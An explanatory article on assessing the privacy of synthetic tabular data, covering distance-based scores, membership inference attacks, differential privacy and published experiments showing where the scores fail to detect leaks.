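# Measuring the privacy of synthetic data without knowledge of the generator

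## What is released, what is measured and who the attacker is

Synthetic data are artificial records that a computer program produces after learning from real ones. Hospitals, banks and statistical offices release them so that outsiders can study the patterns in a dataset without access to the real records. In *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) list synthetic census releases in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, and count more than ten well-funded companies that sell the technology.

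A synthetic dataset can still expose the people whose records were used to make it. Whoever has to measure that exposure often cannot inspect the generator, which may be a vendor's product or a language model behind a paid interface. This has led to interest in generator-agnostic measures, which need no knowledge of how the generator works.

### From real patients to synthetic rows

A hospital might want outside researchers to study which treatments work. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to motivate its audit method. DHDP's *Building a synthetic data network in Canada* describes a similar real project, in which the Digital Health Discovery Platform aims to connect the country's hospitals through synthetic data. Suppose the hospital's table has 12,000 rows, one per patient, with columns for sex, age, postcode, diagnosis and number of heart attacks.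 One row belongs to a 65-year-old man in postcode 30305 who has had four heart attacks.

The generator is the program that turns this table into a synthetic one. *TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) divides its work into two steps. In training, the generator adjusts a set of parameters until they describe the real rows. In sampling, it draws new rows independently from the probability distribution that those parameters define. The simplest generator tested in *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) counts how often each value occurs in each column, then fills each cell of a new row by drawing separately from that column's counts. More elaborate generators also learn how the columns depend on one another. A Bayesian network does this through explicit conditional probabilities, whereas a generative adversarial network (two neural networks that compete during training)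 has no formula that a person could read.

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) argue in *Position* that synthetic data can put patients at risk, although people often assume it can't because no synthetic row is derived from one particular patient. The generator's parameters depend on the training rows, and everything the hospital samples depends on those parameters. An overfitted generator may copy a real row. It may also reveal training patients more subtly, for instance by producing slightly more synthetic rows close to them than close to comparable people.

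Rare patients are the easiest to detect in synthetic data. Removing one of several hundred women with the same common diagnosis hardly changes the learned distribution, but the man with four heart attacks may be the only reason the synthetic table contains anyone like him. Stadler and colleagues measured this on Texas hospital records by attacking five random patients and five outliers, including patients with very high charges or unusually severe illness. The random patients were almost perfectly protected. Most of the outliers had much less protection, and for one of them a table from CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tabular data, helped the attacker almost as much as the real table would have.

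However, a match between the synthetic table and a real patient does not prove a leak, because a generator that has learned how age, sex and heart disease go together could produce the man's exact row without ever having had his record. Amin and colleagues call such a coincidence a phantom disclosure. Houssiau and colleagues count a copy of his row as a problem only if it is more likely to appear when he was in the real data than when he was not. An assessor therefore has to estimate the difference between two situations, only one of which the hospital has produced.

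### Three datasets and two roles

The standard way to estimate that difference is to hold some patients out of training. The hospital randomly splits its 12,000 patients into a training set of, say, 9,000 and a holdout set of 3,000. The generator learns only from the training set, and its output is the synthetic set. Patients in the training set are called members, and the rest are called non-members.

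Because the split is random, any general medical pattern in the synthetic table fits both groups equally well. Amin and colleagues compare this to a controlled experiment in which the training set is the treatment group and the holdout set is the control. If the synthetic table matches the training records more closely than the holdout records, beyond what chance allows, the excess comes from training. The comparison fails if the hospital instead holds back, for example, last year's admissions, because a change in coding practice would then look like a leak. Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022) found in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* that holding back a few thousand records did not make their synthetic data less useful.

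The assessor works for the hospital or for a regulator, holds all three datasets, and knows whether each patient is a member. The attacker has the synthetic table and perhaps some facts about a target, but does not know who the members are. To measure risk, the assessor plays the attacker, guessing who is a member without using the membership labels, and then checks the guesses against the labels.

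The attacker may also hold reference data, which are real records of similar people from another source. The attacker uses these to carry out the attack, while the assessor uses the holdout set to evaluate it. In a clean test, no patient is in both sets, because an attacker who finds the target in the reference data could immediately conclude that the target is a non-member.

### How much the attacker can reach

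Privacy risk is always measured for an attacker with a certain level of access. The table below lists these levels from least to most access, along with the names used for each, because writers use the same names for different levels.

| Access | What the attacker can use | Names in the literature | Generator-agnostic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released data alone | The synthetic table | No-box; black-box | Yes, strictly |
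| Released data with reference data | The synthetic table and similar real records | No-box; partial black-box; shadow-box; calibrated | Yes, strictly |
| Sealed box | The generator, which the attacker can run but not open | Black-box | Only loosely |
| Internals | Parameters, architecture, code | White-box | No |

An attacker with the released data alone has only the hospital's file. An attacker who also has reference data, such as records from another hospital, can judge whether there are more synthetic rows near the 65-year-old than his part of the population would explain. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) argues that these settings deserve the most attention because they resemble an actual release and because an attack that examines only output works against every tabular generator. Such an attack is generator-agnostic in the strict sense.

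Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, define sealed-box access to include two different abilities. The attacker may draw as many new rows as he likes from the generator that the hospital trained, or he may run the same software on his own data. With the software he can build shadow models, which are copies of the generator trained on similar records, some with the target's record and some without, to learn how one record changes the output. The attack of Stadler and colleagues works this way. Their attacker receives a single synthetic table from the hospital but can run the training algorithm himself. He does not need to understand the algorithm, so the attack is generator-agnostic in the loose sense that it can be applied to any generator the attacker or assessor can run.

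Which level is realistic depends on what the hospital offers. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Finding Connections*, doubt that a data owner would hand out the generator. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) leaves out white-box attacks for similar reasons. But Ganev and De Cristofaro observe that the market has moved toward giving customers more access. Until about 2022, companies usually provided one synthetic dataset and then discarded the model; newer products let customers query the model directly and generate as much data as they want. The first two rows of the table fit a hospital that posts one file on a website well enough, but a hospital that runs a query service also needs the third.

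The inconsistent names affect how results can be interpreted. For Amin and colleagues, "black-box" means that the auditor needs no access to the generator, whereas for Houssiau and colleagues it means that the attacker can run the generator on any dataset. *Risk In Context* (2025) calls an attacker with reference data a "shadow box" attacker, although this attacker trains no shadow models. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams attacked synthetic bank records. Entrants in its black-box tracks did not get the target models, but the organisers gave everyone 30 shadow models of each type and revealed their training data. A score from those tracks therefore does not show what an attacker could do with the synthetic file alone.

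### What the attacker tries to learn

Membership inference means trying to tell whether the man's record was in the training set. His presence there would reveal a diagnosis if the hospital had built the table from patients with one disease. Attribute inference means trying to work out an unknown fact about him, such as his number of heart attacks, from facts the attacker already knows, such as his sex, age and postcode. Singling out means trying to find a description that fits exactly one patient in the real table, such as "male, 65, postcode 30305, four heart attacks". Linkage means trying to use the synthetic table to establish that two records belong to the same person, such as a pharmacy's record of the man's sex and postcode and an insurer's record of his age and heart attacks.

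Singling out, linkability and inference come from European data protection law, where an advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, named them in 2014 as the risks that anonymisation must prevent. Membership inference comes from machine learning research. Researchers disagree about how it relates to linkage. Stadler and colleagues treat the two as one problem. Giomi and colleagues object that a successful link implies membership, but an attacker who knows that a person is in the data still cannot say which records are theirs. *Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) goes further and holds that linkage is not an issue for data that a generator creates from scratch. The experiments of Giomi and colleagues partly support this, since linkability was the lowest of the three legal risks on every dataset, though they do not treat it as absent by design.

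An attacker can sometimes single someone out without seeing the release. Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, imagine a dataset of 365 random people and an attacker who guesses "born on 15 March". The chance that this fits exactly one person is 365 × (1/365) × (364/365)³⁶⁴, or about 37%. Singling out therefore counts as an attack only when it succeeds more often than a description of the same rarity would by chance, and for a very specific description that baseline is close to zero. Attribute inference needs a baseline too. If heart attacks are correlated with age, the attacker will guess fairly well even for people who never visited the hospital, so Ganev and De Cristofaro count a violation only where the data reveal significantly more about a person in the training set than they would have revealed without that person.

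### The membership game

Membership inference has a neat baseline, and most of the attack-based measures build on it. Researchers define it as a game between a challenger, whose part the assessor plays, and an attacker. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give the version for models that classify things. Adapted to the hospital, it runs like this:

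1. The challenger draws a training set from the patient population, trains the generator on it and samples a synthetic table.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads he picks a random patient from the training set, and on tails a patient from the same population who is not in it.
3. He gives the attacker that patient's record and the synthetic table, along with whatever else the chosen level of access allows, and keeps the coin hidden.
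4. The attacker computes a score for the record, where a higher score means "more likely a member", and says "member" if the score exceeds some threshold.
5. The attacker wins if the answer matches the coin.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. Stadler and colleagues rescale the probability of winning into the attacker's advantage, 2 × Pr[win] − 1, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

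How the patient is picked changes what the game measures. If patients are picked at random, the assessor can play thousands of rounds on the one table that the hospital means to release, drawing members from the training set and non-members from the holdout set. This needs nothing from the generator except its output. Stadler and colleagues instead let the attacker name a target, such as the man with four heart attacks, and train a fresh generator in every round, with either him or a random stand-in among the patients. This measures the risk to him in particular, but it requires running the generator many times. In *SoK*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) describe the two approaches as measuring average-case and worst-case privacy, and warn that outliers can face a much higher risk than average.

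### Scoring the attacker

Two rates describe the attack at a fixed threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. A stricter threshold lowers both. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

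The AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no sensible attacker would use, such as those that wrongly label more than half of non-members as members. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with averages by comparing two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Although their average accuracy is identical, the first is a serious breach for a few people, while the second is practically useless.

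They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of members the attack finds when its threshold is strict enough that it wrongly flags very few non-members, for example 0.1%. The choice of measure can change the conclusion about an attack. In their tests, a simple attack on an image classifier reached 60% accuracy but found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. What counts as low varies widely. The MIDST contest set the limit at 10%, where the best black-box attack on a single table found 25% of members and random guessing would have found 10%.

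### Differential privacy

An attack score records what one attacker achieved. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against all of them, including attackers nobody has thought of yet. Write M for the whole procedure that turns a real table into an output. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of tables D and D′ that differ in one patient's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

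Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one patient can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10, which allows almost anything. Many systems satisfy a weaker form that adds a tiny constant δ to the right-hand side. The definition can also let D and D′ differ in all of one user's records instead of a single record.

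In the membership game, the guarantee limits an attacker's true positive rate to at most e^ε times the false positive rate when δ = 0, as Houssiau and colleagues explain. For example, at ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can find at most about 0.27% of members. If an attack reliably exceeds this limit, the claimed ε is wrong.

A synthetic table doesn't reveal its ε, because the guarantee applies to the procedure that produced the table. The guarantee fails if any part of that procedure uses the real data without protection. Stadler and colleagues attacked two generators that were supposed to guarantee ε = 0.1, which should keep the attacker's advantage below about 0.11. For two of the five outliers in the Texas hospital data, the advantage was above 0.9. The programs had taken the range of each numerical column and the list of categories directly from the real patients'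 data, outside the protected computation, so a patient with a record-high bill widened the range of the synthetic bills. When the researchers supplied the ranges and categories separately, the attacker's advantage fell within the bound for most of the outliers.

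## Distance-based similarity scores and the leaks they miss

If a hospital's generator has no differential privacy guarantee, the hospital has to judge the finished table in some other way, most commonly by measuring how close the synthetic rows are to real ones. A test then compares this closeness with how close the holdout patients are to the training patients.

### The three scores and the test

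All of these scores start from a distance between two rows. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual one, which adds the Euclidean distance over the numerical columns to the Hamming distance over the categorical columns, the number of those columns in which the rows differ. Suppose the hospital rescales its numbers so that two years of age count as 0.02 and one heart attack as 0.25. The distance between the real 65-year-old with four heart attacks and a synthetic 67-year-old man with three, but otherwise the same values, is then √(0.02² + 0.25²), or about 0.25. If their postcodes also differ, the distance is 1.25.

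Write T for the training set, H for the holdout set and S for the synthetic set. The distance to closest record (DCR) of a synthetic row s is the distance to its nearest neighbour in the training set:

DCR(s, T) = the smallest dist(s, t) over all t in T.

The nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) divides this by the distance to the second-nearest training record. With t₁ as the nearest and t₂ as the second-nearest,

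NNDR(s, T) = dist(s, t₁) / dist(s, t₂).

The ratio lies between 0 and 1. If a synthetic row is 0.25 from the man with four heart attacks and 2.5 from the next patient, the ratio is 0.1, which suggests that the row is close to an isolated person. If the row were in a crowded part of the data and the next patient were 0.26 away, the ratio would be 0.96. The identical match share (IMS) is the proportion of synthetic rows that are exact copies of a training record.

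The benchmark for each score comes from the holdout set. P₅ is the 5th percentile, the value that separates the smallest 5% from the rest.

| Score | The synthetic table passes if |
|---|---|
| DCR | P₅ of DCR(s, T) over S ≥ P₅ of DCR(h, T) over H |
| NNDR | P₅ of NNDR(s, T) over S ≥ P₅ of NNDR(h, T) over H |
| IMS | IMS(S, T) ≤ IMS(H, T) |

If the hospital generates 9,000 synthetic rows, it sorts their distances to the training set and takes roughly the 450th smallest. For the 3,000 holdout patients, it takes roughly the 150th smallest. If the synthetic distance is 0.30 and the holdout distance is 0.27, the table passes.

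Researchers who want to compare generators often leave out the holdout set and report the mean distance, μ = (1/|S|) × Σ DCR(s, T), as a continuous score. A higher mean is supposed to indicate better privacy.

*Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) lists several of the many variants. Some use the median, some compare distances within the real data, and one measures the share of synthetic rows that are closer to a training record than to a holdout record. If the training and holdout sets are the same size, this share should be about 50%. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) adjusts it for unequal sets by subtracting the share expected by chance. For the hospital's split of 9,000 training and 3,000 holdout patients, the share expected by chance is 75%, so if 78% of synthetic rows were closest to a training patient, the adjusted score would be 0.03.

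### Why companies and researchers adopted them

In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) reviewed the public documentation of twelve synthetic data companies. Seven used DCR. Five offered no differential privacy and based their privacy claims on distance scores or on filters that delete synthetic rows too close to real ones. In a later paper on anonymity claims, they add that the European Commission used such scores to assess synthetic records of cancer patients, and that the scores are the only evidence of privacy for several recent generators published at leading machine learning conferences.

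Distance-based scores are attractive mainly because they need less computation and data than attacks with shadow models. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) point out in *ReMIA* that DCR requires no further runs of the generator and only a control set as large as the training set. Attacks with shadow models can take hundreds of training runs, and one needed 75,000 records in total to evaluate datasets of 1,000. A distance score also doesn't require anyone to design an attack or decide what the attacker knows, and measuring it does not degrade the data, unlike the noise required for differential privacy.

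The scores also detect what they were designed to detect. MOSTLY AI, one of the vendors, says DCR targets real data that someone has perturbed with noise. If a supplier changed every patient's age by a year and called the result synthetic, nearly every row would be 0.01 from a training patient, and the table would fail badly. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity by inserting known proportions of real records into synthetic tables. Most of the privacy measures they examined rose with the amount inserted, typically in proportion to it.

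### Attacks on tables that passed

A synthetic table that avoids wholesale copying may still expose some of the people in its training data. Yao and colleagues tested this by running membership inference attacks on tables that had passed the distance tests. They used three datasets: Adult, a sample of the 1994 US census; a Portuguese bank's marketing records; and a sample of the 2011 census of England and Wales. They paired each with three older types of generator: IndHist, which draws each column separately; BayNet, a Bayesian network; and CTGAN. For each of the nine combinations, they picked 100 outlying records as targets and generated tables both with the target in the training set and with a random record in its place. The experiment produced more than 10,000 synthetic datasets.

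In seven of the nine combinations, all 500 tables tested per target passed a strict test that required a pass on DCR, NNDR and IMS together. The only failures came from BayNet. On the British census data, 12% of its tables failed the strict test and 1.1% failed the DCR test. On the bank data, 0.4% failed the strict test and none failed the DCR test.

Yao and colleagues then attacked the targets with shadow models. In most of the combinations, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a considerable fraction of the targets, and for some it exceeded 0.8. Even the occasional failed test was uninformative, since on BayNet's census tables the attack worked just as well when the researchers restricted it to tables that had passed. Changing the test's cut-off did not help either. For BayNet on Adult, they tried every cut-off from the minimum distance to the 10th percentile, and every table passed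 each time, including a table trained on a record that the attack detected with an AUC of 0.84.

Another comparison, again for BayNet on Adult, found no link between the mean distance and the attack's success on each target. AUCs ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0 whatever the mean distance was. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the tables for different targets came from training sets that differed by a single record, so their mean distances could hardly have varied much. The result does show that one score for a whole table cannot identify which people are exposed, but the comparison could not show whether the score can rank a safe generator above a leaky one.

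The second half of the study concerns diffusion models, newer generators that learn to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. Yao and colleagues trained ten TabDDPM and ten ClavaDDPM models on Czech bank data and generated one synthetic table from each. All twenty tables passed the DCR test. The researchers then applied an attack developed for the MIDST contest to 200 members and 200 non-members per model, and counted how many members it found at a threshold strict enough to flag no non-members.

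The black-box version, which trains shadow models but does not inspect the target model, found more than 5% of members on most of the tables and more than 10% on some. The white-box version, which needs the target model, found more than 20% on all ten TabDDPM tables and on more than half of the ClavaDDPM tables. Random guessing would on average rank about one of the 200 members above the highest-scoring non-member, so finding ten or more is very unlikely to be luck. The true false positive rate may be above the reported 0%, because a sample of 200 non-members could easily contain no false positives even if the true rate were around 1%.

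For TabDDPM, the correlation between a table's mean distance and the share of members found was 0.47 for the black-box attack and 0.11 for the white-box attack. For ClavaDDPM, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.03. If a larger distance meant better privacy, they should be clearly negative, but each is based on only ten tables. The standard 95% confidence interval for the 0.47 correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.85, and the intervals for the other three include moderately negative values. The diffusion experiments therefore give good evidence that a table can pass the DCR test and still leak, but very little evidence about whether mean distance ranks tables correctly by privacy.

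### The person from Holland

A synthetic table can leak even when none of its rows is close to a real one. The record with the highest AUC in the nine classical combinations belongs to the only person in Adult whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". That country appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables when CTGAN's training set included this person, and in none when it didn't. The attack reached an AUC of 0.94, yet every table from this combination passed all the distance tests.

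Even without shadow models, an attacker who answered "member" whenever the Dutch value appeared in the country column would be right for about 92% of the tables whose generator was trained on this person and for all of the others. That corresponds to an AUC of 0.96 (0.92 plus half of the remaining 0.08).

The probable cause is that the generator took its list of categories directly from the real data, as did the supposedly differentially private generators that Stadler and colleagues broke. Such a generator can only produce countries that appear in that data. In *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines exploited the same weakness by planting records whose unusual values would show up in the output.

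Distance misses the leak because each of Adult's 15 columns counts equally. A synthetic row with the Dutch birthplace but a different occupation, education, marital status and race from the real person differs in at least four categorical columns, so its distance is at least 4. A row that matches the person in everything except the country, which is the United States, has a distance of 1. By the DCR measure, the second row is the greater privacy risk, although it could describe any number of Americans. Yao and colleagues found that the synthetic rows with the Dutch value were not the closest ones to the real person's record.

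The test also dilutes the signal across rows. The 5th percentile of 1,000 distances is roughly the 50th smallest, so the one revealing row could shift it by only one place in the ranking, even if that row had been very close to the real person.

An assessor could add a check for values that occur only once. Yao and colleagues accept this but argue that leaks can also come from combinations of ordinary values, and that each kind of leak would need its own check, which someone would have to think of first. Some current distance-based scores ignore categorical columns. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) computes its DCR ratio from numerical columns only, so a unique country could not affect the ratio, though the paper also runs attacks.

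### Passing the test with real people in the file

Yao and colleagues used ordinary generators, but Ganev and De Cristofaro constructed tables by hand to find out what the tests would miss. They drew 2,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and split them equally between a training set and a holdout set.

The simplest "synthetic" table was an exact copy of the holdout set. It passes the test automatically because the two sets of distances being compared are identical. For the hospital, this would mean publishing the full records of 3,000 real patients. A generator never sees the holdout set, so it wouldn't copy it by accident, but the example shows that the test protects only the people in the training set.

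A second, more worrying table contained every outlier in the training set, each moved by an imperceptible amount, along with the point (0, 0) repeated 5,000 times. It passed all three tests. The training set had 108 outliers, so the near-copies made up only about 2% of the table and fell entirely below the 5th percentile, a range the DCR and NNDR tests do not cover. Because each outlier had been moved, there were no identical matches to count. A table like this would fully expose the most unusual tenth of the population.

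Deleting synthetic rows that are too close to real ones can make privacy worse. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 100,000 tables from the true bell curve, without training any model on the data, and filtered each one this way. When they plotted the remaining points together, holes showed the positions of all 108 training outliers. Searching for every outlier becomes much harder as dimensions are added. The method located 84% of outliers within 12 hours in three dimensions, but only 1% in four. But an attacker who has one person in mind and can ask the generator for rows with chosen values can check for a hole around that person within seconds, even in more than 100 dimensions.

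The tests also reject harmless tables. Of 1,000 fresh tables drawn from the true distribution, which cannot leak anything about the training set, only 274 passed all three tests. All of them passed on IMS, but only 48% passed on DCR and 38% on NNDR. A DCR pass rate of about 50% is expected for a perfect generator, because its synthetic and holdout distances follow the same distribution and the test simply compares a percentile of each, with no allowance for chance. When one synthetic table was kept fixed and the real data was redivided 1,000 times, the table passed 380 times.

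A perfect table passes only about half the time, yet nearly all of Yao and colleagues' tables passed, probably because real generators are imperfect. The rows they produce tend to be somewhat less realistic than holdout records and therefore further from the training data, and this margin can conceal a leak. Steier and colleagues note that distances well above the holdout level indicate lost accuracy, so a pass by a wide margin may be a sign of poor data rather than good privacy. Rounding can have a similar effect. In a 25-dimensional version of the bell curve, sorting the numbers into bins and using the Hamming distance raised the pass rates for DCR and NNDR from about 65% to nearly 100%, although the tables came from the same source.

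### When the score itself leaks

A distance score is computed from real patients' records, so anyone who sees it learns something about them. Vendors often show the scores to customers as proof that a table has passed. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the hospital lets users submit a table and receive its score. The attacker submits a synthetic table and notes the number of exact matches with the training set. He then adds a row for the 65-year-old man with four heart attacks and submits the table again. If the number of matches goes up, the man was in the training set. An attacker who does not know how many heart attacks the man had can try each possible number until one produces a match.

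In the researchers' tests, this attack identified membership perfectly with two queries in under a second. Three established attacks on the same target mostly had AUCs below 0.66, and some took more than 120 hours.

Their reconstruction attack, ReconSyn, does not need a target at all. It works in three stages:

1. The attacker draws a large sample from the generator, groups the rows into clusters and takes the smallest clusters as the regions where outliers probably are.
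2. He generates more tables, keeps the rows that fall in those regions and looks up their distances to the training set. A distance of zero means that he has found a real record. The service reports only a summary for the whole table, but he can isolate one row by submitting it with, for example, 100 copies of a common row whose distance he already knows.
3. He takes the near misses and changes one column at a time, keeping each change that reduces the distance, until it reaches zero.

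The researchers tried this against five generators, including CTGAN, and the ranges below cover all five. Adult Small is a six-column version of Adult, and MNIST contains small images of handwritten digits, treated as tables.

| Dataset | Columns | Training outliers | Recovered by sampling | Recovered after the column search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Small | 6 | 192 | 96–100% | Not needed |
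| Adult | 14 | 116 | 0–44% | 78–95% |
| Census | 41 | 193 | 15–84% | 82–99% |
| MNIST | 65 | 488 | 0% | 80–99% |

The attacker needs no real data and no knowledge of the generator's design, but must be able to draw any number of tables from one trained generator, submit edited tables for scoring, and see the exact scores whenever a table passes. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that commercial platforms offer all of this. A hospital that posts one file doesn't give an attacker this access. When limited to a single query, ReconSyn recovered 8–17% of the outliers in Adult Small, with most of its guesses wrong, and none in the other datasets.

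Most of the leak comes from the scores, not the generator. On Adult Small, the attack still recovered more than 95% of outliers from generators trained with differential privacy at ε = 0.1. It also recovered about 79% of all training records when the "generator" filled each column with random values. The scoring service computes its scores from the real data without adding noise, so the generator's privacy guarantee does not cover them.

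Adding noise to the scores would restore the guarantee, but every query would use up part of the privacy budget, so the vendor could no longer promise unlimited data. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" would reveal less, though Ganev and De Cristofaro think a patient attacker could still reconstruct approximate records. The simplest precaution for the hospital is to calculate the scores internally and not let outsiders query them.

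### Distance as a first screen

The more modest argument for distance scores is that they make a good first screen. An assessor could run this simple test on every table, reject those that fail, and reserve more demanding attacks for the rest. In the talk *Empirical privacy metrics*, Desfontaines, a specialist in differential privacy who is otherwise scathing about these scores, accepts that measurements of this general kind can serve as warning signs, as long as nobody treats the absence of a warning as proof that the data is safe.

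Some evidence supports this. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, several of whom work for the vendor Aindo, deliberately made generators overfit and found that most measures responded to that too. Overfitting is closer to how leaks arise in practice than inserting real rows. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data* (Fantino, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) compared DCR and NNDR with the average AUC of four attacks, for four generators on three datasets. Attacks tended to be more successful when the scores indicated higher risk. Mixup, a crude method that blends pairs of real rows, did worst on both the scores and the attacks.

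However, the attacks in that comparison infer membership mainly from how close the synthetic rows are to a record or how densely they surround it, so they measure much the same thing as the scores. None of them used shadow models. Fantino and colleagues concluded that CTGAN resisted attack well, with AUCs below 0.6, whereas Yao and colleagues detected the Dutch record from CTGAN's output with an AUC of 0.94. These findings are compatible because the first averages over many random people and the second concerns a single outlier. Fantino and colleagues also report a false alarm on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, where the generator TVAE had a high-risk NNDR although the attacks on it mostly failed, apparently because it had reproduced only part of the population.

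Other researchers have also found that attacks can succeed against generators that score well. Haney and colleagues had some success attacking every combination of dataset and generator they tried. They say that standard open-source metrics very often rated those generators safe, but they give no figures, and their firm sold differential privacy. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) makes a similar point about Avatar, a generator whose creators used DCR and NNDR as evidence of its privacy. Even Steier and colleagues, who worked for the vendor Gretel, call attacks a more direct measure of the risk that DCR and NNDR try to capture.

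A distance-based screen saves money only if it separates the tables that need further testing from those that don't. In seven of Yao and colleagues' nine combinations, it would have rejected nothing, so the assessor would have had to run every attack anyway. In Ganev and De Cristofaro's experiment, it would have rejected 726 of 1,000 harmless tables. The screen is still worth the few minutes it takes as a check for gross errors, such as a supplier delivering lightly edited patient records, provided that the assessor allows for chance before rejecting a table and attacks the tables that pass.

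Even this check is less informative when developers build generators around it. *TabKDE* (2026) describes a generator that repeatedly splits the training data in two, learns how far records in one half typically are from those in the other, and spaces its synthetic rows accordingly. A good DCR result for such a generator mostly shows that it met its design target.

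## Attacks that use only the released data

A leak harms particular people, but a distance test gives only one result for a whole synthetic table. A membership inference attack scores each person separately. The simplest attacks calculate that score from the generator's output alone.

### From a score to an attack

In the membership game, the attacker gives each patient's record x a score f(x) and says "member" if the score exceeds a threshold. The membership attacks below differ mainly in how they calculate f(x) from the synthetic table S. To test an attack, the assessor runs it on, for example, 1,000 training patients and 1,000 holdout patients.

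Suppose three members are at distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 from their nearest synthetic row, and three non-members are at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The member is closer in six of the nine possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. With a threshold of 0.15, the attack flags one member and no non-members. With a threshold of 0.4, it flags a second member but also one non-member.

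An assessor can compute the AUC without choosing a threshold, but a real attacker has to choose one without seeing any labels. *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* (van Breugel, Sun and colleagues, 2023) suggests the median score as a default, which labels half of the candidates as members. This makes sense only if about half of them are members, and an attacker usually doesn't know whether that is true.

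### The same distance, applied to one person

The simplest score is the distance to the nearest synthetic row, with a minus sign so that closer records score higher:

f(x) = −(the smallest dist(x, s) over all s in S).

The attack uses the same kind of distance as the DCR test. The DCR test starts from the synthetic rows and reduces their distances to one percentile, while the attack starts from a person, measures the distance to the nearest synthetic row and compares it with other people's distances. A few badly exposed patients may not affect the percentile at all, but the attack ranks them at the top.

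Ganev and De Cristofaro hid near-copies of 108 outliers in a synthetic table that passed all three distance tests. Hardly any holdout record has a synthetic row that close to it, so an attack with a strict distance threshold would find all 108 outliers, or about 11% of the 1,000 members, with almost no false positives.

The attack still has the weaknesses of the distance it uses. It would probably miss the person from Holland, for the same reason that the DCR test did. It also tends to flag common types of patient, who have a synthetic row nearby whether or not they were in the training set.

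### Counting neighbours and estimating density

One close row may be an accident. An overfitted generator tends to return to the same places again and again, so a second attack counts the synthetic rows within a radius r of the candidate:

f(x) = (number of rows s in S with dist(x, s) ≤ r) / |S|.

If the radius is too small, nearly every candidate scores zero, and if it is too large, the count includes rows unrelated to the candidate. Fantino and colleagues set it to the median distance from a real record to its nearest synthetic row, so about half of the real records have at least one synthetic row within the radius.

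Kernel density estimation replaces the circle's sharp edge with a gradual decline. It places a small hill K of width h on every synthetic row and averages their heights at x:

p_S(x) = (1/|S|) × Σ K_h(x − s).

A row very close to the patient's record adds a lot to the score, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The attacker now has to choose the width h instead of the radius.

None of these scores needs reference data, and van Breugel and colleagues argue that this is their main flaw. A peak in the synthetic data may mean that the generator memorised someone or that many such people exist, and it is impossible to tell which from the synthetic data alone. The density also depends on how the hospital records its data. If it replaces bills with their logarithms, the largest bills move closer together and a sparse region becomes dense, although the information is the same. This flaw affects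 rare patients most, because an attack based on high density almost never flags them and so makes them seem safe.

### Dividing by the normal density

Van Breugel and colleagues' own attack, DOMIAS, divides the synthetic density by the density of similar people in a reference dataset R:

f(x) = p_S(x) / p_R(x).

A ratio well above 1 means the generator produces more records of this kind than you would expect from the population. The example below counts records within a fixed radius instead of estimating densities. Suppose the attacker has 9,000 real records from another hospital, as many as there are synthetic rows.

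| Patient | Synthetic rows nearby | Reference records nearby | Synthetic share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 30, admitted to give birth (member) | 180 | 180 | 2% | 1 |
| Man, 65, four heart attacks (member) | 6 | 1 | 0.07% | 6 |
| Man, 80, rare blood disease (non-member) | 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 1 |

Density alone gives the woman a score 30 times higher than that of the man with four heart attacks. The ratio ranks him first because his type of record is six times as common in the synthetic table as it should be. The woman is also a member, but records like hers are so common that including hers has no visible effect on the table.

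The ratio also solves the problem with logarithms, because rewriting a column multiplies both densities at x by the same factor, which cancels out. The cancellation is exact only for the true densities, and estimates from a limited number of records can still change somewhat.

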